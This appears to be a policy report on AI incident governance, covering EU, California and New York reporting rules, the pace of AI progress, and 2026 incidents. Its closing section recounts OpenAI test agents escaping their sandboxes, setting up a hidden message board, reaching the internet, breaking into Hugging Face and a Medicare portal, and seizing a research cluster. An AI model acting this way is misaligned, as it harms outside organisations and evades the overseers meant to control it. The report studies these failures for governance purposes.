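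Developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the state. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. It also covers the theft of a model's weights, but only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, according to the definition quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). If a criminal group stole a developer's most dangerous model, the developer could therefore have no duty under this part of the law to report the theft until somebody was hurt. The EU's Code is stricter on this point. It asks for a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights.

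New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that an earlier version tied incidents to much greater harm, such as death or serious injury to 100 people. New York gives developers less time to report incidents than California does, and the reports go to a new office in the state's financial regulator.

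### Who must report what, and when

| Rule | What companies must report | To whom | How fast | What the recipient may do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for systems that it supervises | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 days for a death; 15 days otherwise | Take measures, including a recall |
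| AI Act, Article 55, and the Code of Practice (models with systemic risk) | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; in the Code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | Demand information, test the model, require changes or withdrawal, impose fines |
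| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Pass reports to other agencies and publish an anonymised yearly summary; the attorney general can seek fines |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incidents | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Assess developers and publish yearly reports; the attorney general can seek fines |

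The reporting duty in Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, as Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Predictable Paths*. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements, but it delayed only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. However, Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in the postponed sections. Until those rules apply, providers seem to have no systems to report on.

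The amended Article 111 exempts high-risk systems that are on sale before the postponed rules begin from almost the whole Act, including Article 73, unless their design later changes significantly. The duties of deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, are also postponed. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), these include notifying the provider of a serious incident before notifying the authorities. So Article 73 probably has little practical effect before December 2027, and many older products will stay outside it after that. This is an inference from the Act's structure, and a cautious provider might report anyway.

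The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents (2025) confirms that the EU AI Act contains no duty to report an ordinary "incident", so a hospital that catches a dangerous AI-generated summary before a nurse acts on it doesn't have to tell anyone outside. Disruption of critical infrastructure must be reported only if it is both serious and irreversible. Read literally, that condition could exclude a failure that stopped a country's card payments for a day.

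One trigger, a "widespread infringement", does concern harm across borders. It can include an unlawful practice that harms people's collective interests in at least three member states at the same time. But the draft guidance quotes a definition that requires the same operator to be responsible in each state. If three companies in three countries sell products with the same fault because they all use the same model, together they probably would not meet this condition.

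### What these rules can achieve

Defenders of the current approach argue, with good reason, that a rule for one general-purpose model also affects everything that depends on it. If OpenAI catches a fault before releasing an update, it protects a hospital, a bank and a software firm that all use the model, even if no assessor knows they are connected. Article 55 of the EU AI Act also requires providers to consider risks to the EU as a whole, which goes beyond a safety check on a single product.

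This reply is right about faults in a shared model, but it works less well for faults that different models have in common. As the last section showed, models from competing developers often make the same mistakes, and each developer could test its own model without learning that its competitors' models would fail on the same day. A provider also knows little about what its customers have connected to its model. For these reasons, model-level duties still count as case-by-case regulation under the definition used here, though they cover much more than rules for single uses do.

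Experts are optimistic about such duties. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, weapons of mass destruction and discrimination. The survey listed 27 measures that providers of large models could take. Each expert rated how far they agreed that each measure would reduce four kinds of systemic risk, and chose the ten they thought would work best together.

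| Measure | Experts who agreed that it would be effective, across the four risks |
| --- | --- |
| Reporting of safety incidents and sharing of security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Independent audits of models before release | 62–87% |
| Outside assessment of companies' testing procedures | 63–83% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Limits set by a third party that halt development or release | 51–78% |

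Almost two-thirds of the experts included independent audits among the ten measures they chose. At least 91% considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible. Many compared incident reporting to aviation's system, and several wanted reports to cover near misses, which the AI Act leaves out. One expert warned that regulators could receive more reports than they could use.

The survey recorded what a particular group of experts believed in 2024, so it can't show that the measures work. The researchers approached 303 people, and 76 (25%) replied. Only about six of them (7.9%) worked in industry, and about eight specialised in critical infrastructure. Three of the six researchers worked at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules. The researchers acknowledge that people who worry more about AI may have been more likely to respond. Even a random sample of 76 would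 have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the order of the measures in the table means little.

A more important limitation for the argument about preparedness is that Uuk and colleagues told participants to assume that each measure was legally required, that companies carried it out well, and that a competent regulator supervised it. This was a sensible way to compare the measures, but it means that high scores are not evidence against some critics' objection to existing law, which is that companies carry out such measures badly or that regulators cannot supervise them. All the measures were also for providers to carry out, so the experts could not rank a government's emergency plan against an audit. The closest item was regular safety drills within companies, which was not among the researchers' eight priorities.

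### Harms that appear only in aggregate

Suppose an AI assistant gives slightly poor financial advice that costs each of 10 million people €20 a year. The total loss is €200 million a year, but no single case would trigger a report under Article 73. The total would not qualify in California either, because SB 53 counts the damage from a single incident. Similarly, a small error in recruitment tools or benefit decisions could change many people's lives without giving any of them a complaint that a regulator would call serious.

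In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), Noam Kolt similarly argued that proposals such as the AI Act mainly addressed immediate risks and neglected the rare events and broad social harms that could matter more. He called for "algorithmic preparedness", a set of principles for making regulation more forward-looking. He was writing about earlier proposals, and the final Act includes duties for models with systemic risk, so part of his criticism is now out of date. The examples above suggest that part of it still holds.

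Better regulation could close much of this gap where the harm is measurable. A regulator could ask large providers for regular figures on errors and complaints, test samples of their models' answers, and combine the results across companies. Bank supervisors already look for danger in the whole financial system as well as in individual banks. A slow loss of trust or of human influence would be harder to regulate this way, because no company causes it alone and people disagree about how much of it is harmful.

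### Causes spread over many actors

Regulators usually hold a company responsible on the assumption that it knows about a risk and can control it. That assumption is often wrong in the AI supply chain that Reed and colleagues describe. For example, a bank may not know about a weakness in its tool because a supplier kept the information confidential. Punishing the bank for a fault it could not have found may do little to prevent similar faults.

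Reed and colleagues would keep the bank primarily responsible, but give each supplier duties that match its knowledge and its power to prevent harm. Microsoft, which supplies AI services, helped fund their work, though the proposal would probably increase suppliers' duties. EU law is moving slightly in this direction. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes an amended Article 25, which applies when another company modifies or integrates a high-risk system. The original provider must then cooperate, share documentation and known limitations, and give the other company the technical access it needs for testing.

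These arrangements will be harder to apply to AI agents. Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on input from 23 experts, note that agents choose tools and data sources as they work, so the conditions that cause an incident may never have existed during testing. Investigators then depend on records of what each component did. The AI Act requires providers and deployers to keep logs for at least six months, but it does not specify that the logs must cover an agent's tool use, changes to its memory or the tasks it passed to other agents. If an attacker corrupted an agent's memory slowly, the earliest logs might also be deleted before anyone noticed.

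Regulators could fix many of these problems by requiring common log formats, longer storage and warnings about known faults to everyone further down the chain. They could not find every dangerous interaction beforehand because there are too many combinations, so even under good rules, investigators would discover some only after the harm had begun.

### Protection that benefits everyone but is paid for by few

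Like the banks in Schwarcz's account, AI developers have too little reason to prevent harm that falls mostly on others. Suppose a safeguard costs €10 million and prevents an expected €50 million of damage. If the developer would have to pay for only €5 million of that damage, adopting the safeguard would leave society €40 million better off but the developer €5 million worse off.

Regulation is the standard remedy, and a better one than crisis preparedness. A law can require every competitor to adopt the safeguard at once, so the most careful developer doesn't lose business to the others. Fines or liability can also make the developer pay more of the cost of failure. This gap therefore supports stricter rules more than it supports the claim that rules cannot work.

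Inspectors can only enforce safeguards that someone has worked out how to describe and check, which is easier for a security test than for good judgement in a crisis. Countries face the same incentive problem, because a government that pays for thorough testing also protects its neighbours, so each may prefer to wait for another to pay. Companies and agencies also have too little reason to invest in coordinating with one another.

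### Open-weight and foreign models

The AI Act applies to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU, and it has no general exception for open-weight models with systemic risk. Uuk and colleagues listed Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B among the models that the 10²⁵ threshold probably covered in 2024. So before release, regulators can treat an open-weight model much like any other.

Regulators have fewer options after a model's weights are released. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model, but downloaded copies keep working. A criminal can also remove the safeguards from a copy and has no reason to report the result. The best regulation would therefore concentrate on the period before release. One measure in the survey would require a developer to offer a powerful model through its own servers first, and to publish the weights only once monitoring had given enough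 confidence that the model was safe. This would reduce unexpected harms, but it would do nothing about weights that are already public or stolen.

Borders cause a similar problem. Someone outside the EU can attack a European hospital with a model that its developer never offered in the EU. Many countries also have few laws that would produce a warning. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) has 105 entries on reporting serious AI incidents. Of these, 27 are provisions in laws or policies that require or recommend some form of reporting, and 78 record that no such rule exists. The UK has 44 provisions on general-purpose AI across the study's four areas, but only two on serious incidents.

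International agreements could narrow this gap, but national regulation can't close it. For models already in circulation, the only realistic alternative to preparing for misuse is hoping it doesn't happen. Of the five gaps, this one most clearly supports the case for preparedness.

### Reports sent to bodies unable to act

Reporting a failure helps to stop it only if somebody reads and understands the report and has the authority and means to intervene. The trade publication Forkast reported that only nine of the 27 EU member states had fully designated their AI Act authorities in June 2026. The figure comes from a single outlet, but it fits with the Omnibus, which gives the late establishment of national authorities as a reason for the delay. California's Office of Emergency Services already exists and has experience with disasters, but SB 53 gives it no power to order a developer to stop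 a model.

On paper, the EU's authorities have stronger powers and some tight deadlines. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains that a national authority that receives a report under Article 73 must take appropriate measures within seven days and notify the Commission immediately. If the hospital's and the bank's suppliers both filed reports, the Commission could notice that their products shared a model. This notification requirement is probably the most useful part of the system for detecting correlated failures, but few reports are likely before 2028.

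Other procedures are slower. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act against a product that the office alone supervises, the Omnibus gives the office up to four months to say whether it will. *The Law of Stop* points out that the Act limits the time for corrective action but not the time an authority may take to decide that action is necessary. These periods are reasonable for a dispute about compliance but too long to help a hospital whose systems have just failed. Even with a two-day deadline for the first report, the worst damage would often be done before the report was due.

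Legislators could close part of this gap by shortening the deadlines, paying for more staff and letting an authority suspend a model while it investigates. The Omnibus states that the Commission should give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise. But a power to suspend a model helps in an emergency only if officials know whom to call at the developer, how to verify that the model has stopped, and what hospitals will use in the meantime. Regulation and preparedness start to overlap here, because officials need planning and practice to use the power that the law gives them.

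### Regulating the technology as a whole

Some legal scholars conclude that regulators should spend less effort on individual uses. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Yonathan Arbel, Matthew Tokson and Albert Lin argue for regulating AI as a technology, as well as its applications. The case is strongest for dangers common to every application. If developers can't reliably make a model pursue the goals they intend, separate rules for medicine, banking and recruitment will each address only a symptom of that problem, and a new use may have no rules at all.

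Governments already regulate some technologies in this way. A nuclear reactor, for example, needs a licence whether it powers homes or a research laboratory. Critics can reply that AI is less uniform than reactors, and that a broad law could burden harmless software and favour large companies, which can afford the lawyers, over small ones. The EU has compromised by adding rules for models to its rules for uses. The two American laws go further towards regulating the technology because they apply to frontier developers whatever their customers do with the models, but they mostly require developers to disclose their activities rather than seek permission.

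Rules for the technology as a whole would deal well with defects that all products share and with models that nobody should release, but they would not necessarily limit dependence. A regulator could license an excellent model after careful tests, and every hospital in the country could then buy it. An ordinary power failure at the developer's data centre could still disable the model in all of them. To prevent that, somebody has to supervise how organisations depend on shared suppliers. In finance, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act obliges banks to keep registers of their technology suppliers and lets authorities oversee the suppliers that matter most to the sector. Regulators could require a similar register for AI in hospitals, power grids and public offices, which would give emergency planners a list of the organisations to call when a shared model fails.

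## Does the pace of AI progress leave time to write the rules first?

A register of the organisations that depend on each AI model could take the EU years to create. The European Commission proposed a similar register for banks in September 2020, as part of the Digital Operational Resilience Act, and banks had to comply from January 2025. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025) argues that AI is changing far faster than the usual policy cycle, and that safeguards against a new threat also take time to develop. If this is right, some rules will arrive after the harm they were meant to prevent, and governments will need another way to cope in the meantime.

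### Two timelines

The AI Act took longer still. The Commission's April 2021 proposal included no duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, 63 months after the proposal. The first duties for high-risk uses are due 79 months after the proposal, unless the EU postpones them again.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, produces a widely cited measure of technical progress. It gives a model a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to attempt the same tasks. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it is likely to complete half the time.

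| Date | The AI Act | METR's 50% time horizon for a leading model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | Seconds |
| March 2023 | Parliament is still working on its version | About 5 minutes (GPT-4) |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 2 hours 17 minutes (GPT-5) |
| August–September 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | About a working week (GPT-6 Astra) |
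| December 2027 | Duties for the listed high-risk uses are due to begin | Unknown |

These figures come from different versions of METR's tests, so they are only roughly comparable. Egan and colleagues give the figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The working-week figure comes from METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes that figure from a report in The Information.

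Some laws take effect faster than the AI Act. California's SB 53 took effect about a year after it was introduced, although it followed a bill from February 2024 that the governor vetoed. Counting from the earlier bill, the process took 23 months.

Suppose, then, that a rule takes 24 months from first draft to enforcement. If task length doubles every d months, it grows in that time by a factor of

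2^(24/d)

Estimates of the doubling time for the length of software tasks AI can complete vary. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. For models released since 2023, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 165 days with its old tasks and 131 days with a larger set. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months for the chart before the November update, and Faisal gives 3.6 months for the updated chart.

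| Doubling time | Growth in task length over 24 months |
| --- | --- |
| 7 months | 11-fold |
| 165 days | 21-fold |
| 131 days | 48-fold |
| 4 months | 64-fold |
| 3.6 months | About 100-fold |

METR's change of tasks alone raises the result from 21-fold to 48-fold, so any single row deserves little weight. But even the slowest trend implies a large change between when an official drafts a rule and when a company has to follow it.

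Task length does not measure harm. A model that can do a week's programming is not 20 times as dangerous as one that can do two hours' worth, because harm also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards surround it and which organisations rely on it. The faulty update in the first section's invented case needed no new capability. Danger could also rise faster than task length. A model that helps a novice with nine of the ten steps in an attack may be almost useless to him until it can also help with the tenth.

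Tests for AI models also go out of date. According to Egan and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 36% on a test of PhD-level science questions in 2023. A year later OpenAI's o1 scored 77%, better than human experts, and GPT-5 reached 85% in 2025. Kolt and colleagues report that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, expected that AI would be unable to solve the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test, for at least several years. OpenAI's o3 then solved over 25% of them, compared with 2% for earlier models. If a legislature wrote a particular test into law, every new model could be passing it before the law took effect.

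### Progress in tests and at work

METR's tasks are easier to measure than most work because each one is self-contained and has a clear criterion for success. The people who set the human times start each task without background knowledge. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to new employees or freelancers, who need longer than someone familiar with the project. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean reliable performance. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

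The November update included more open-ended tasks, and the models did worse on them. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff asked models to design new tests for AI and found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares the benchmark trend with records from inside AI companies. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after an adjustment for unclear instructions and broken tools. Extrapolations from METR's results give a task length 33 times the OpenAI figure.

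This is a serious objection to taking the benchmark trend literally, but it weakens the argument about pace less. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take 20 to 35 months if real tasks follow the same trend. That is roughly the time needed to write one rule. Naam's more important claim is that the length of real tasks also grows much more slowly, but he bases this on a rather short period, from June to October 2026.

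OpenAI's own figures show fairly fast but uneven progress. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded at 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

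Progress may also be speeding up because developers use AI to build AI. METR spent about eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

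Outsiders cannot check this properly. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. The disagreement matters because an acceleration that depends on spending may end when the money runs out, whereas AI that improves AI could keep it going.

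### The time before a capability spreads

New technologies have often spread before people learned to use them safely. AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives the example of road deaths, which rose with the number of cars for much of the twentieth century. Complaints about car safety peaked in 1965, and deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of cars kept growing. Seat belts, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving helped, but they came decades after cars had become common. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that society needs to adapt to AI as well as change what the models can do. But AI may leave much less time to adapt than cars did.

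In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls the time available the adaptation buffer, the period between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability. The buffer exists because the best model costs more to train each year, while matching an older model's abilities quickly becomes cheaper. Within a couple of years, Toner writes, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop. Governments can delay access to a dangerous capability, but to prevent it indefinitely they would have to monitor more and more people and machines. Toner would use the delay to strengthen defences, for example by helping power companies improve their cybersecurity or by stockpiling protective equipment against a pandemic.

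The length of the buffer is uncertain. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. Epoch expected the gap to shrink. In 2026 the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote that publicly available capabilities were "at most a few months" behind the frontier (*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Knight First Amendment Institute). Their figure includes models that the public can use only through a developer's servers, where the developer can refuse a request or close an account, so a criminal who wants unrestricted use may have to wait longer.

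Even Epoch's longest estimate is shorter than the 24 months in the illustration. If legislators began drafting a rule on the day a capability first appeared, it would come into force between 2 and 19 months after the capability became widely available.

Defences can also come too late. Suppose that a new model can break into a common type of hospital equipment, that an open-weight model can do the same nine months later, and that hospitals need 18 months to replace the equipment. The hospitals would then be exposed for nine months. Toner suggests that developers can help close such a gap by postponing the open release, and that better forecasts can let the replacement work begin before the capability exists. In this example, three months of delay and six months of warning would together close the gap.

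Toner thinks several new threats within a few years could overwhelm any attempt to adapt, and she does not apply her argument to AI systems that escape human control. Her argument also offers little help with correlated failures, because a faulty update reaches every customer at once.

### Waiting for evidence

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a timing problem in governing technology, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, governments can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and households depend on it, and change has become slow and expensive. This makes the evidence dilemma worse, because the longer governments wait for better evidence, the harder it becomes to act on it.

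Kolt and colleagues argue that late intervention may not work at all. Closing a border can keep out an epidemic in its first days, but it achieves little once the disease has spread widely at home. The case for closing it is therefore strongest early on, when officials know least. Kolt and colleagues expect the same of AI failures that spread through connected systems. They suggest, for example, that officials could tighten safety standards when early results from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) show a dangerous capability, before the final results are in.

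The argument for acting early is that delay multiplies the losses in a cascade, while the costs of early action usually just add up. Suppose a regulator sees signs of a fault in a widely used trading tool, and such warnings are correct one time in twenty. Suspending the tool costs €5 million and stops any further damage. If the fault is real, it has already caused €10 million of damage. The regulator could find out for certain by waiting a week.

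| Damage during the week, if the fault is real | Expected cost of suspending now | Expected cost of waiting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grows by €10 million a day | €5.5 million | €4.25 million |
| Doubles every day | €5.5 million | €64.25 million |

The regulator should wait in the first case and act in the second, even though the evidence is the same in both. This supports Kolt and colleagues' argument where harm does multiply, but officials would have to judge which case they were in before they had seen a week of damage.

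The weaker part of the argument is the claim that early action is cheap. If hospitals and banks cannot work without a model, switching it off may itself start a cascade. If suspension costs €100 million instead of €5 million, acting at once has an expected cost of €100.5 million, compared with €69 million for waiting, even if the damage doubles every day. A regulator is therefore justified in acting on weak evidence only if users can manage without the model for a while. Backup arrangements help by reducing the cost of a false alarm.

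Premature rules can also do lasting harm. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software and proposed requiring every product to give it a way to read private messages. Courts and the executive branch later reversed these policies, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the policies had lasted, they would have made the internet less safe.

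### Slow adoption

Kapoor and Narayanan are the best-known defenders of the view that AI is a "normal technology", meaning that it will change the economy gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Companies have to turn a new capability into products, reorganise their work around it and comply with regulation, and each step takes time. On this view, progress in laboratories is a poor guide to how soon society will change.

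AI can spread quickly among individual users even if hospitals and power grids adopt it slowly. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. But systemic risk, in the sense used in finance, comes from uses like running a hospital on AI, not from asking a chatbot for a recipe. If hospitals and power grids adopt AI slowly, governments have time to require registers and backup arrangements first, which is a good reason to write such rules now. Slow adoption is less reassuring once a tool is in use, because the model inside an approved tool can still change quickly.

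Slow adoption gives no comparable protection against misuse because, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, an attacker can use a new capability without first reorganising a company. They are less alarmed than many researchers, partly because tools that find software flaws on a superhuman scale have been freely available for years, and defenders now rely on them. But they admit that earlier changes of this kind were painful. When the internet was young, 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks.

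They therefore recommend resilience, such as better security testing for hospitals and closer screening of orders for synthetic DNA. People who disagree about how fast AI will transform the economy can agree on much of this. But Kapoor and Narayanan also explain that governments have done little of it because it requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, which slow governments handle badly. The pace of AI is therefore a problem for both preparedness and regulation.

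### Uncertain forecasts and outdated plans

Forecasters disagree widely about how fast AI will progress. Bengio and colleagues think progress could plausibly slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically before 2030. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI able to automate all AI research will arrive in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Other forecasters expect comparable advances to take decades.

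Given this uncertainty, Mowshowitz sensibly concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a fast scenario allows or if it fails when the crucial events don't happen in 2027. A government plan that spends the entire emergency budget on one dramatic year would fail the second test.

Fast progress also makes crisis plans go out of date. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between annual reviews. A plan that lists the models criminals use, or assumes that an attack needs a team of skilled programmers, could mislead its users. A list of whom to call at each developer stays useful for longer, provided somebody checks the numbers, and a hospital's ability to work on paper should stay useful even longer. Exercises can reveal which parts of a plan no longer work, but only if governments keep paying for them in years without a crisis.

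### Which version of the argument survives

Some legal rules become outdated faster than others for the same reason. A compute threshold or a named test can become obsolete within a few years, while a duty to report serious harm or let inspectors examine a model remains useful whatever the model can do. Kolt and colleagues describe the AI Act as difficult to amend, but note that it lets the EU change some key provisions and fill in details through standards and the code of practice. The EU can also legislate quickly when it wants to. The Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties in November 2025, and the change was law by the following summer.

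Some dangerous AI capabilities will probably become widely available before specific rules or defences against them are in place. This will happen if the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability first appearing and becoming widely available, is shorter than the time needed to legislate and repair weak systems. That seems likely for cyberattacks and less certain for biological weapons, where an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The argument does not depend on superintelligence or on METR's fastest trend. The pace of AI does not show that rules are futile or that governments should prepare for crises instead of regulating.

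Governments can shorten the time they take to make rules. Egan and colleagues recommend contingency plans for particular AI risks, so that officials can act faster when a risk materialises. If a ministry has already drafted an emergency rule, consulted the affected companies and checked the rule's legal basis, it might need weeks instead of 24 months to bring the rule into force. It would still have to notice in time that the emergency had begun.

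## What have recent AI incidents shown about detection and response?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic found that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during training and tests. The agents seem to have done little lasting damage, but the companies took between a week and several months to notice. These cases are the best evidence so far of how people might handle the early stages of an AI emergency. A faulty software update in July 2024 had nothing to do with AI, but it is more useful evidence of what happens when thousands of organisations fail at the same time.

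### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the tests measured how well models could find and exploit flaws in software. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and were not supposed to reach the internet. The tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some agents looked for the answers on other companies' systems. An unreleased research model, running without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its public products, carried out most of the attack.

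The first signs came two months earlier. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note for other agents in a shared software service, which became an unauthorised message board. By 26 May agents had also found a way onto the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed both behaviours in late May. On 4 July the agents' heavy activity crashed the shared service, and the security team opened an incident the next day. It removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. But the people leading the response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI resumed the tests, and by 8 July the agents had both a message board and internet access again.

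Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the early signs as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Detection partly worked, because someone at the company saw the behaviour more than six weeks before the break-in. But the information didn't reach the people who later had to decide whether to restart the tests, and they probably took a crashed service for an ordinary fault.

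The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on Saturday 11 July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the intrusion early the following week, with help from a language model that sorts security alerts. Its staff closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and informed the police. They also changed the alert system so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend had slowed them down.

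Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The providers of the first models it tried had safety filters that blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. Such models are hard to control after release, but this one was the responders' best tool, and Hugging Face advises others to choose and check one before they need it.

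When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it did not know who was responsible or which model the attacker had used. By then the agents were inside OpenAI's own networks, where they eventually gained full control of a research cluster. An alert at OpenAI on 19 July led its staff to investigate and begin stopping the tests. They connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

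Hugging Face could protect itself without knowing who the attacker was, but only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source. OpenAI began doing so eight days after the break-in, because of an alert about its own systems. Hugging Face's announcement had described an autonomous attacker that seemed to use security-research software. Any developer running tests of that kind could have checked its own records the day the announcement came out.

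OpenAI isolated the model's weights, delayed some training and put stricter limits on internet access. It now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. New rules specify who must respond and who may stop or restart a run.

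OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company improved its monitors after studying the attack, and a known kind of attack is easier to catch. The more useful finding may be that OpenAI already monitored many training runs this way before July but had not extended the monitoring to these tests.

### The Medicare portal

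While investigating, OpenAI found that another agent had broken into an Australian government website. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved data, some of it non-public. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

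OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review that covered billions of training and test runs. It told the government on 10 September by emailing a public address for security tips. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first looked at the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach only nine days after the email arrived.

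Three delays added up to 92 days. For up to 54 days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. For another 29, it knew but did not tell the Australians. That second delay was almost twice the longest reporting deadline in the EU, California or New York rules, though the breach might not be reportable under any of them. The last nine days passed inside the Australian government. Better monitoring could have shortened only the first delay, but a phone number and an agreed way to mark a message as urgent could have removed most of the other two.

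The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information", and that it would now notify affected organisations immediately. This is a reasonable rule when a breach may still be under way, although recipients will have to handle more false alarms.

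The government told its departments to review the security of outdated computer systems and commissioned a rapid review of the case. On 10 November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* says that Australia will require companies to report immediately when their models go rogue. But the recommendation was only that the government should "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), from a small site that tracks such incidents. The government did not publish the review's findings, so other countries can't learn much from them about why the warning moved so slowly.

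### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

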